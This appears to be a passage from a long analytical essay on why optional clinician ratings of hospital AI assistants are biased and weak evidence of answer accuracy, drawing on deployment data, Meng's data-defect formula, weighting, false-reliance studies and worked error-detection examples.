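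The mix of raters affects the overall rejection rate. The 50 cardiology ratings give a rate of 20%. If physicians and nurse practitioners had left 25 ratings each, and each group had rejected answers at the same rate as it did, the overall rate would have been 46%, even though the tool's answers were no worse.

### Why people stay silent

Many potential critics of an assistant never use it, so they never rate it. At Duke, 8,306 provider accounts became eligible for Scout in July 2026. By 6 August, 2,671 of the account holders had completed the required course, and 2,080 of those, a quarter of everyone eligible, had used the tool. A clinician who distrusts such tools, or who has no time for an 11-minute course, is unlikely to be in that quarter.

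Others try the tool and stop. In Yeh and colleagues' data, 59.8% of new users came back in the month after their first use, and 45.9% were active in the sixth month. Five of the 28 physicians in the Saint-Luc pilot stopped using it after an initial look. People stop for many reasons, including a change of rotation, but if dissatisfied users leave sooner, the remaining users will be easier to please. Average scores could then rise while the answers stay the same. An analyst can check for this by following only the users who were active throughout.

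Lack of time is the most obvious reason why people who do use the tool leave no rating. Griot and colleagues suggest that rating takes time from patient care on a busy ward, so clinicians rate only conspicuously bad or unusually helpful answers. The software did not require users to rate an answer before continuing, and they had little reason to rate one that was merely good enough. These explanations are plausible, but the team inferred them from the pattern of ratings and did not ask the users who left none.

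Some tasks produce no ratings. Physicians in the Saint-Luc pilot used the assistant to write notes in 73 conversations, 15% of the total, and left no feedback on any of them. A doctor who dislikes a drafted sentence can rewrite it, and the correction then appears in the patient's note but not in the log. The pilot's ratings therefore gave no information about note writing, which grew to 21% of conversations after the rollout.

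A user may also leave no score because a wrong answer looks right. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke evaluating a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the error, so ordinary users might not have complained. The clinicians caught it before any affected summary reached a patient's chart.

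Clinicians can also report errors outside the rating tool. Shah and colleagues describe a Microsoft Teams channel for troubleshooting that Stanford ran alongside the thumbs icons during its pilot. A clinician who reports a wrong answer there, or to a colleague in the IT department, may feel no need to click a thumb as well. Duke relied on informal channels, but as use grew, it could not sort problems quickly enough through them. A retrieval fault in May 2026 led it to build a structured error report into Scout.

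Fear of blame is harder to observe. Scout's users agree that the hospital logs their usage and may contact them about it, which is reasonable for safety but makes a rating feel less private. If the invented doctor who approved the wrong anticoagulant dose has already prescribed it when the pharmacist calls, reporting the error in the answer also records the doctor's own mistake. Fear of blame would then suppress reports of the errors that had reached a patient. None of the deployments described here measured how often this happens.

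*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* does not measure how many users think that nobody reads the feedback, but this belief is at least easy to counter. In the deployment the paper describes, staff linked every feedback entry to an investigation record and gave each investigation an outcome. One possible outcome was to ask the clinician what they had expected, which would show them that somebody had read their comment. A hospital could test whether such replies raise the rating rate by sending them to half of its raters.

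### Bias in either direction

Optional scores can be too harsh if angry users are more likely to leave them, or too kind if fans are. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, and its users would reject 100 of them if they had to accept or reject each one.

- If users rate 10% of the answers they dislike and 1% of the others, the log will contain 10 rejections and 9 approvals. The rejection rate will appear to be 53%.
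- If users rate 1% of the answers they dislike and 5% of the others, the log will contain 1 rejection and 45 approvals. The rejection rate will appear to be 2%.

The true rate is 10% in both cases. Trip Database believes that its dissatisfied users report more, which would make its ratings too negative. The German chatbots' ratings may be too positive, since people in longer sessions were more likely to leave one.

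The observed odds of rejection (rejections divided by approvals) equal the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely users are to rate an answer they dislike than one they like. In Unell and colleagues' data, the observed odds are about 1 to 2. If users were ten times more likely to rate an answer they disliked, they would reject only about 5% of all answers. If they were three times more likely, the figure would be 14%, and if they were a third as likely, it would be 60%. The published data are compatible with all three rates. A vendor who says complaints are overrepresented may be right, but should be able to say by how much and how they know.

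### How far off an average can be

For scores from 0 to 10, there is an exact formula for the gap. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives it for any set of data that covers only part of a population. In the terms used here, it is:

**mean of rated answers − mean of all answers = ρ × σ × √((1 − f) / f)**

- *f* is the rating rate, the share of all answers that received a score.
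- *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of the scores that all answers would have received, which measures how widely they spread around their mean.
- *ρ* (rho) is the correlation, across all answers, between the score an answer would get and whether anyone rated it. It is positive if users are likelier to rate answers they like, negative if they are likelier to rate answers they dislike, and zero if rating has nothing to do with liking. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

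The formula can be derived by giving each answer a mark of 1 if someone rated it and 0 if nobody did. The mean score of the rated answers is the average of mark times score over all answers, divided by *f*. Subtracting the mean score of all answers leaves the covariance between mark and score, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, here *σ* for the scores and √(*f*(1 − *f*)) for the marks. Dividing the marks' standard deviation by *f* gives the square root in the formula.

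At a rating rate of 1.6%, the square root is about 7.8. If *σ* is 2 and *ρ* is 0.05, the bias is 0.05 × 2 × 7.8, or about 0.8 points. A tool that would average 7.0 if users rated every answer would appear to average 7.8. Both *σ* and *ρ* are assumptions, because Unell and colleagues collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, not 0-to-10 scores, and nobody knows what the unrated answers would have scored.

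A correlation (*ρ*) of 0.05 is not small when so few answers have a rating. If users think half of all answers deserve a 9 and the other half a 5, a *ρ* of 0.05 means that they rate about 22 of every 1,000 answers they like and 10 of every 1,000 they don't. Even if nobody rated an answer they disliked, *ρ* in this example would only reach 0.13.

The same numbers show how little 1,196 ratings may be worth. A common measure is the effective sample size, which *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (2023) defines as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. For a large population it is roughly *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²), and *σ* cancels out. With *ρ* at 0.05, the 1,196 ratings are worth 6 or 7 random ones. The result depends heavily on *ρ*:

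| ρ | Bias in points, if σ = 2 | Random ratings that would be as informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 650 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 41 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 6 or 7 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 1 or 2 |

The smallest value in the table comes from Meng's example of a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about –0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as informative as a random sample of 400. The *ρ* for ratings of a medical assistant might be that small, in which case the bias hardly matters, or it might be much larger, because an opinion about the answer is the main reason anyone has to click. A hospital can estimate *ρ* by requiring ratings on a random set of answers. If these average 7.0 while the optional scores average 7.8, and *σ* is 2, then *ρ* is about 0.05.

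Collecting more optional scores doesn't reduce the bias if the share of answers that get rated stays the same. The usual 95% margin of error for 1,196 scores with a standard deviation of 2 is about 0.11 points, far smaller than a bias of 0.8. If the tool gave ten times as many answers and collected ten times as many scores, the margin would shrink to 0.04 and the bias would still be 0.8. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

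*Big data, big problems* (2021) defends a very large COVID-19 survey that critics had judged by *ρ*. It objects that *ρ* leaves out every source of error except sampling bias and does not help anyone decide whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends. The second objection applies to hospitals. If scores are always 0.8 too high, a drop from 8.5 to 7.5 in the week after a model update is still a real drop and a good reason to look at the answers. This holds only while the same kinds of people keep rating the same kinds of answers. At Saint-Luc, the rating rate fell to about a sixth of its earlier level as the tool spread to new groups, so comparing scores from before and after the rollout would be unreliable.

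Meng also notes that the formula assumes trustworthy recorded values. A 10 that someone clicked by accident breaks that assumption.

### The widest range the data allow

We can put limits on the true rejection rate without guessing *ρ* by considering the two extremes for the unrated answers. In the last 19 weeks of Unell and colleagues' study, users rejected 39% of the answers they rated. At a rating rate of 1.6%, those rejections make up about 0.6% of all answers. If users would have accepted every unrated answer, the true rejection rate is 0.6%. If they would have rejected every one, it is 0.6% plus 98.4%, or 99%. Using the 33% from the whole period gives a range of 0.5% to about 99%.

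The width of this range always equals the share of answers without a rating, whatever the ratings were:

| Deployment | Rejected among rated answers | Possible rate among all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Academic medical centre, last 19 weeks | 39% | 0.6% to 99% |
| Saint-Luc, pilot | 47% | 2.7% to 97% |
| German rheumatology chatbots | 7% | 3% to 61% |
| Eye clinic ("disturbing") | 26% | 25% to 29% |

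The range is just as wide for a 0-to-10 scale. If 1.6% of answers have a score and those scores average 8, the average for all answers could be anything from 0.1 to almost 10.

The German chatbots had a 93% approval rate from 2,671 ratings, but another 3,620 answers were not rated. Without an assumption about those answers, the ratings show only that users would have liked between 39% and 97% of all answers. Nobody expects the true figure to be at either end, but the range is useful because it separates what the ratings establish from what an analyst has added. Any narrower claim about all answers relies on an assumption about the people who did not rate, and the analyst should state it.

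### What weighting can repair

The most common remedy is to weight each group's ratings by its share of the questions asked. An analyst can calculate those shares because the log records the role and department behind every question, rated or not. Suppose physicians asked 60% of the cardiology questions and nurse practitioners 40% (invented shares). The weighted rejection rate would be 60% of the physicians' 90% plus 40% of the nurse practitioners' 2.5%, or 55%. The unweighted rate was 20% because nurse practitioners had left four fifths of the ratings.

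Weighting corrects the mix of groups, but it assumes that within each group, rated answers resemble unrated ones. If they don't, weighting can make the estimate worse. Suppose cardiology physicians were ten times as likely to rate an answer they disliked as one they liked, while nurse practitioners were equally likely to rate either. By the odds rule, physicians would then reject about 47% of all their answers, and the true rate for the department would be 29%. The unweighted estimate of 20% is 9 points too low, while the weighted estimate of 55% is 26 points too high because weighting gave more influence to the group whose ratings were most distorted.

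Weighting also makes the result depend on fewer people. In the cardiology example, each physician's rating counts six times as much as a nurse practitioner's, and the 50 ratings carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. This 25 is also called an effective sample size, but it is not the version that takes *ρ* into account. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the usual version reflects only the extra variance from unequal weights and ignores any remaining selection bias. Because the 25 does not show whether angry physicians were likelier to click, a report that gives an effective sample size should name the version it uses.

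Small groups also limit what weighting can correct. Unell and colleagues' data include 17 types of provider and 129 departments, which makes 2,193 possible combinations for 878 ratings. Many combinations will not exist in practice, but many of the real ones must have one rating or none. An analyst can merge similar departments, or adjust for role and department separately, but then has to assume that residents in oncology rate like residents elsewhere. Weighting cannot correct for a group with no ratings, such as the note-writing conversations in the Saint-Luc pilot.

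Weighting by task and model version also makes sense where the log allows it, since both may affect rejection. None of these adjustments uses the most important information, how the users who didn't leave ratings felt about their answers. Unell and colleagues propose directly asking groups with low response rates and interviewing people who do not rate. Residents would be a good group to start with because they use the tool often, but the analysis has only 21 of their ratings. If a hospital randomly picked 200 answers given to residents and got the residents' verdicts on most of them, it would learn more about how residents see the tool than it could by reweighting those 21 ratings.

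## Whether a high score means a correct answer

If users scored every answer, non-response bias would disappear, but a hospital still could not tell from the scores how many answers were right. A high score is a sign of a correct answer only if wrong answers get high scores less often than right ones do. The size of that difference determines how much a high score is worth:

**odds of error after a high score = odds of error before × (share of wrong answers that score high ÷ share of right answers that score high)**

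Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and users would give a 9 or 10 to 80% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. An answer with a high score would then have an 8.9% chance of being wrong, which is so close to 10% that the score is hardly useful. If users gave high scores to only 20% of the wrong answers, that chance would be 2.7%.

No team that deployed an assistant appears to have published these two shares for its answers. The available evidence is less direct. Some studies compared satisfaction against a proxy for accuracy, and others recorded what physicians did when a tool gave them wrong advice.

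### What a user can judge

Clinicians often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer. They depend on the assistant most in these cases, which are also where their scores are least informative. The doctor who gave a 9 to the wrong anticoagulant dose could not have recognised the mistake without already knowing the right dose, and would then have had little reason to ask.

Users also score an answer before its effects appear. Too much anticoagulant may cause bleeding days later, when a different clinician is on shift, or may cause no visible harm.

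Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing in the text marks where a fact is missing. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that only 10% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained inaccuracies, but 47% left out clinically relevant information, mostly from the physical examination or the history of the complaint. Reviewers rated the average potential harm of an error at only 0.57 out of 7. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one may omit less, but its omissions will be just as hard to notice for someone who hasn't read the record.

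A user who cannot judge the content can still be misled by the writing, the level of detail and the references. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which Qazi and colleagues planted errors in an AI's advice. One case was a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis. The AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that the physicians had never received. An invented test result makes a wrong diagnosis look better supported than an honest guess.

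Physicians may not be more careful with advice when they know a machine wrote it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists and adopted it at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed it came from. That is sensible if the two kinds of advice were equally good, but the ratings cannot show whether they were.

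### Satisfaction with references that did not exist

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* comes closest to testing whether satisfied physicians have received good answers. Five mid-level physicians at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel, none with formal training in language models, brought 50 dilemmas from the care of their own patients. The study had two stages:

- In the unblinded stage, each physician put five dilemmas to GPT-4o, to o1 (an OpenAI model that reasons before answering) and to OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that answers from the medical literature. They could ask up to ten questions per dilemma and knew which model they were using.
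- In the blinded stage, each physician sent five new dilemmas to the research team and received four answers to each. Researchers had obtained three from the same models and written the fourth after searching the literature by hand. All four had a similar layout, length and style.

The physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight statements. Median satisfaction with the models' answers was 4 in both stages, whether the physicians had obtained the answers themselves or were rating anonymous ones (p = 0.90).

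A researcher who knew neither the source of an answer nor its ratings then looked up the references. Of the 1,344 in the models' answers, 298 (22%) did not exist. OpenEvidence invented none of its references, but o1 invented 65%, so nearly all of the 298 came from o1. The physicians were no less satisfied with o1's answers. In both stages, satisfaction across all the models' answers had only "weak and inconsistent" correlations with the quality of the citations, including their relevance to the case.

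The research team suspects automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. A simpler explanation is that nobody can tell a reference is invented without searching for it, and the physicians had less reason to search than they would have had on a ward, because the ethics board did not allow anyone to rely on these answers in treating patients. However, they probably also had more time to search.

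The study's main weakness as a test of accuracy is that nobody judged whether the answers were right. It used citation quality as a proxy for accuracy, but a model can recommend the right treatment and invent a reference for it. A physician who likes that answer has judged the important part correctly. Models also give wrong answers supported by real references. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, describes a comparison in which NYU Langone Health in New York tested general and clinical models on three sets of clinical questions. The clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, did worse than the general models. The questions and model versions differed from Soroka's, but the result is a reason not to assume that a tool with flawless references is the most accurate.

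The sample was also small. With 25 answers per model in each stage, the study could reliably detect a difference in satisfaction of about half a point but might have missed a smaller one. The middle half of the overall ratings lay between 3.5 and 4, and ratings that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with anything else. Several authors worked for the study's sponsor, although a blinded researcher who had not collected the data ran the analysis. All three models are now old, so the 65% figure can't be used to estimate how much current tools invent.

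The answers that researchers wrote themselves, however, contained only real references, and physicians who didn't know which answers these were rated them higher for reliability (p = 0.042), new information (p = 0.034) and clarity (p = 0.010). Their overall median was still 4, the same as for the models. Because the study compared eight statements, a few small p-values could arise by chance, and none of these three would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. But the physicians may have sensed a real difference that one overall score would not have shown.

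### Citations and false reliance

To measure false reliance, researchers need to know what physicians would have answered without the tool. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this using CORA, an assistant they made that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to the sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and judged whether each source supported it, and finally kept or changed their own answer.

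Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

An average like this mixes good and bad reasons for changing one's mind, so Chanda and colleagues used two further measures. Each covers only decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right and the other was wrong.

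- **Relative AI reliance** covers the 171 decisions in which the physician began with a wrong answer and CORA's was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer, 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the 48 decisions in which the physician began with the right answer and CORA's was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer, 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

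An ideal user would score 100% on both measures. Someone who accepted whatever CORA proposed would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so these physicians clearly exercised some judgement. The 17 decisions in which a physician gave up a right answer for a wrong one are cases of false reliance, and they account for the shortfall from 100% on the second measure.

The results look very different once they are split by whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

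| What the physician did | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after starting with a wrong one | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA's was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own right answer when no source seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a source did. The counts in the bottom row are small, but the 95% confidence intervals for how often physicians kept the right answer (79% to 100% without such a source, 17% to 53% with one) do not overlap.

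Whether the citations caused the change is less certain. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, and physicians judged the sources after reading CORA's answer. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources more generously. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show some physicians a wrong answer with a convincing source and others the same answer without one.

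Nobody in the study gave CORA a satisfaction score. Still, a physician who has decided that a source supports an answer, and has changed their own answer to match, has good reason to rate it highly. The 15 mistakes would then appear in a log as successes. The answer in the invented dose case could also get a high rating. If the doctor had opened the linked guideline, they would have found the dose under the heading for patients with healthy kidneys, which a hurried reader could take as confirmation.

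Physicians also kept a wrong answer in 61 decisions where CORA's was right, more than three times the number of cases of false reliance. If they had given those 61 right answers low scores, the scores would have made correct answers look wrong. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so these physicians would have done better on this test by accepting every answer. But exam-style questions with a fixed list of options are easier for a model than cases on a ward, so a hospital should not take the 87.5% as a reason to stop checking a model's answers.

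Training may not remove the problem. In the Lahore trial, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. On six written cases, those who could consult accurate advice throughout averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those whose advice was wrong in three cases averaged 73.3%. Bihorac notes that the trial cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone took it. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased AI predictions, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

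Light editing, like a high score, doesn't show that a draft is correct. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries of 100 admissions at NYU Langone. Residents edited the AI-written summaries less, which could have been mistaken for approval, yet the senior physicians who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. Small warned in Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*) that AI can "convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". NYU Langone has since linked every fact in a summary to the original note. This makes checking faster, but the CORA results are a reason to count how often users open the links, because unopened links may only make a summary more convincing.

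### Ease of use and popularity

Clinicians can find a tool easy to use even when it makes many errors. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises hospital records. The team evaluated 706 summaries from the seven hospitals of Mount Sinai, a New York health system. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use. An automated detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 short statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, about seven per summary.

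Yesil Science calls these statements fabricated, but that label depends on the detector's accuracy. In a test of only five summaries, the detector matched physicians' judgments on 96.95% of statements. If its error rate were the same everywhere, the true figure would be between about 9% and 15%. But its error rate could be higher elsewhere. At Duke, a manual review cleared most of the claims that a similar check had flagged in Scout. The detector also doesn't show how many of the flagged statements could have harmed a patient.

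On average, the summaries drew on 5.8% of the patient's notes, and a clinician could not tell from the text of a summary which notes the tool had left out. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so the tool did not necessarily miss 94% of the facts.

In the same survey, only 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification, although almost all of them found the tool easy to use. The detector's results suggest that their doubts were reasonable. A hospital that can ask only one survey question about accuracy will learn more by asking whether clinicians would act on an answer without checking it than by asking how much they like the tool. However, the responses would show only a general level of trust, not which summaries were wrong.

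Averaging scores is also a problem because the same tool can produce summaries with different meanings from the same patient's record. In Mount Sinai's data, when the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A 10 for the first version is therefore weak evidence about the second.

Popularity is also an unreliable guide to whether answers are correct. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) examined medical GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can publish in OpenAI's online store. They asked each of 1,500 GPTs one exam-style clinical question five times and calculated four automatic measures of hallucination. One was a grade given by another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The others measured how closely an answer matched the question and how uncertain the model was. For the 1,000 most-used GPTs, the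 correlations between these measures and user reviews ranged from –0.045 to 0.073, all close to zero.

This result has limited bearing on clinicians' scores. The store is open to the public, and most patients are less able than a doctor to spot a medical error. The analysis also appears to have used the number of reviews rather than the star ratings, since the number of positive reviews had a correlation of 0.9999 with the number of conversations. If so, it found that GPTs with many reviews were no more accurate than GPTs with few, but didn't test whether those with five stars were more accurate than those with three. Star ratings might not have answered that question either, because only 573 of the 6,233 medical GPTs in the store had any rating, and 536 of those averaged four stars or more, a ceiling effect that could hide a real link with accuracy.

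### When ratings follow accuracy

Clinicians do notice some errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. On 11 occasions, a rater found a hallucination or other incorrect information in an AI-written summary. According to one summary, doctors had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's diabetes control was worsening. The rater checked the full record and found that they had raised it because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. Worsening control is the usual reason for raising the dose, so an ordinary user would have had no reason to doubt the summary's explanation. The 11 detections do not show how many errors the raters missed.

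The CORA study provides better evidence that clinicians' judgements can follow accuracy. Three physicians judged the sources for each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues went by the majority. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Majority view of the sources | CORA wrong | CORA right |
|---|---|---|
| No source supports the answer | 13 | 25 |
| At least one source supports the answer | 11 | 143 |

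CORA answered 24 of the 192 questions (12.5%) incorrectly. The error rate was 7.1% among answers that seemed to have support and 34% (13 of 38) among the rest. The judgement "no source supports this" would therefore have been a useful warning, with a sensitivity of 54% (13 of 24) and a positive predictive value of 34%.

These judgements differed from an optional score in almost every important way. The physicians opened every source and had to decide one narrow question about it. They had instructions above each item to set aside whether they believed CORA's answer. They were working in their own field, and each verdict came from three people. Nearly half of the wrong answers still passed. An optional score from one busy user would probably be worse at identifying wrong answers, although no study has compared the two.

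Structured review helps for similar reasons. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin developed the PDSQI-9, an instrument for rating AI-written summaries of patient records. *Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization* (Lammert, 2025) reports that it performed strongly at identifying both good and bad summaries. Using it takes much more effort than clicking a rating. According to UW Health's *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026), physicians had to read each summary and compare it with the full chart, which the hospital calls mentally draining. The ratings are accurate largely because physicians check the chart. Adding the instrument's questions to a rating box would not produce the same accuracy, because users would answer from memory.

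Careful reviewers can also like a text they know contains errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared discharge narratives for 100 admissions at the University of California, San Francisco. Reviewers judged the two kinds similar in quality and preferred them equally, although the AI-written ones were more likely to contain errors and scored higher for potential harm (0.84 against 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 7). Their judgment may be reasonable, because both harm scores were low and a reviewer might accept a small error in exchange for a clearer account. But an overall preference cannot show whether a reviewer accepted errors for that reason, or whether another reader would agree.

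A specialist's score on a familiar topic deserves more weight than most. If a kidney specialist had asked for the anticoagulant dose just to save time, they would have noticed a wrong figure, so a 9 from them would have been good evidence that the dose was right. Such scores are probably a minority, since people ask less often about what they already know. An analyst could look for them by sorting questions by topic and separating out the scores users gave within their own specialty. If kidney specialists average 6 on questions about kidney dosing while everyone else averages 9, somebody should check those answers before relying on the overall mean.

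Satisfaction still matters to a hospital, even though it doesn't measure accuracy. A correct answer does no good if it arrives too late or if the clinician can't find the relevant line in it. A tool also can't help clinicians who won't use it, and most clinicians made better decisions with CORA. Satisfaction is a good measure for deciding whether to shorten answers or speed up the search, and a hospital can use it this way without claiming anything about correctness.

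### Satisfaction presented as proof of accuracy

A survey of users of iatroX, a clinical reference tool, reports "perceived accuracy" as 30 of 40 responses, or 75%. The word "perceived" correctly marks the figure as an opinion. A sales presentation that shortened it to "75% accurate" would wrongly present that opinion as a measurement. The tool's actual accuracy could be higher or lower, because users may doubt a tool that is right 95% of the time or trust one that is right 60% of the time.

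When 30 of 40 users call a tool accurate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. That range covers only the uncertainty about what share of all users would say the same. More responses would narrow it but would show nothing more about whether the tool's answers are correct.

Studies sometimes infer the quality of answers from clinicians' opinions of them. Brooks (2026) reports that physicians from several continents generally preferred answers from language models to answers written by people, and ranked the human answers lowest in every subgroup. Brooks cautiously concludes that the models "may provide clinically acceptable" health information, and calls the study exploratory. But the physicians' preference doesn't show that the answers they liked better were safe, or that they had the means to judge this.

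Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes a pilot at NYU Langone that asked clinicians how accurate they thought a summarisation tool was. The 22 participants had volunteered, and the hospital had chosen the group for its earlier involvement in digital health projects. According to the paper, such people are likely to be more receptive to new technology. Their views are useful for planning a wider trial, but would be a poor basis for telling the rest of the hospital that the tool is accurate.

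Safety figures can also come from a tool's users. The medical reference service epocrates describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford of MedAgentBrief, which emailed draft summaries to senior hospital doctors overnight. The doctors who used the drafts also reported the pilot's safety outcomes. Users are well placed to report harm they notice, but if they report none, they may have missed harm that occurred.

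The pilot also shows that users can perceive a larger benefit than the measurements support, even for something they experience directly. Two thirds of the physicians felt that the tool saved them time. Median documentation time fell for five of seven physicians, by at most 2.9 minutes, and the savings were not statistically significant. With only seven physicians, the pilot could easily have missed a real saving. The physicians also said that the main benefit was mental relief, so both findings can be true as long as the feeling of saving time is not reported as minutes saved.

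Asking who decided that the answers were right, and what they compared them with, is usually enough to judge a vendor's accuracy claim. If the vendor's users decided by rating answers in the app, the claim is about satisfaction, which even the makers of DR. INFO did not count as evidence of correctness. The vendor can still report the figure accurately, for example as "94% of the clinicians who rated an answer thought it was accurate", along with the number of ratings and the number of answers.

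A hospital can test whether its own high scores are evidence of accuracy. Experts would grade random samples of high-scoring and low-scoring answers against the patients' records, without seeing the scores. If the true error rates were 5% and 15%, about 140 answers in each group would give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Equal error rates would mean that the scores carry no information about correctness. The result would apply only to the kinds of answers that people score, and the hospital would have to repeat the test after changing models, because a new model may write more persuasively when it is wrong.

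## How many errors the scores would catch

A hospital can also treat low scores as warnings of errors. A warning depends on three events, and the chance of catching an error is the product of their probabilities:

**chance of catching an error = chance that someone rates the answer × chance that the rater notices the error × chance that the rater then scores it low**

A score can reveal an error only if a clinician rates the answer, notices the error and marks the answer down for it. Most wrong answers are never rated. In the invented case, the doctor rated the answer without noticing that the anticoagulant dose was wrong, and the pharmacist noticed the mistake but still gave the answer an 8.

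### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, and the hospital counts any score below a set cut-off as low. Every input is an assumption. The rating rate is the one Unell and colleagues found for thumbs ratings, and the other values are round numbers.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers with a clinically significant error | 3% |
| Answers that receive a score | 1.6% |
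| Rated errors that the user notices and scores low | 40% |
| Rated correct answers that the user scores low for other reasons | 10% |

Of the 300 wrong answers, users rate about 5 and give about 2 of them a low score. Of the 9,700 correct answers, they rate about 155 and give 15 or 16 a low score. The hospital receives about 17 low scores, of which about 2 are for wrong answers. The sensitivity is 0.6% and the positive predictive value is about 11%. By chance, about one in seven batches of 10,000 answers would contain no flagged errors.

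The 40% may be too high. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each one, so at most 35% caught it. According to epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so some must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in.

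The 10% rate of low scores for correct answers may be an underestimate. Unell and colleagues found that users rejected a third of the answers they rated. If a third of the 160 scores in the example were low, only 2 of those 53 low scores would be for errors, and the positive predictive value would fall to under 4%. Some of the rejections in their study may have been for real errors, though, so the true value there could be higher.

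The example also assumes that users who notice an error are no more likely than others to leave a score. If they were ten times as likely, they would flag about 19 errors and the positive predictive value would rise to about 55%, but about 281 of the 300 errors would still go unflagged. This assumption affects the result more than any other, and no deployment has measured it.

An average chance can also hide large differences between users. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on software that writes notes from recorded consultations at a large US hospital system. Physicians left written feedback on 467 of 50,123 consultations (0.93%). One physician wrote 151 of those comments, and 415 of the 470 physicians wrote none, so this feedback could not catch any errors in the notes of those 415. The comments still showed that problems existed,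 and 72 of the comments were about medication errors.

### What more ratings would add

The next table holds the number of errors at 300 and varies the other inputs. The middle two rating rates come from the Saint-Luc pilot and the German rheumatology chatbots.

| Answers that receive a score | Errors caught if users notice and score low 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5.8% | 3 | 7 | 14 |
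| 42.5% | 26 | 51 | 102 |
| 100% | 60 | 120 | 240 |

Even if users rated every answer, they would miss 180 of the 300 errors, assuming they give low scores to 40% of errors. They would also give low scores to 970 correct answers, so someone would have to read 1,090 answers to find 120 errors. The positive predictive value would still be 11%, because a higher rating rate adds false alarms and real errors in the same proportion.

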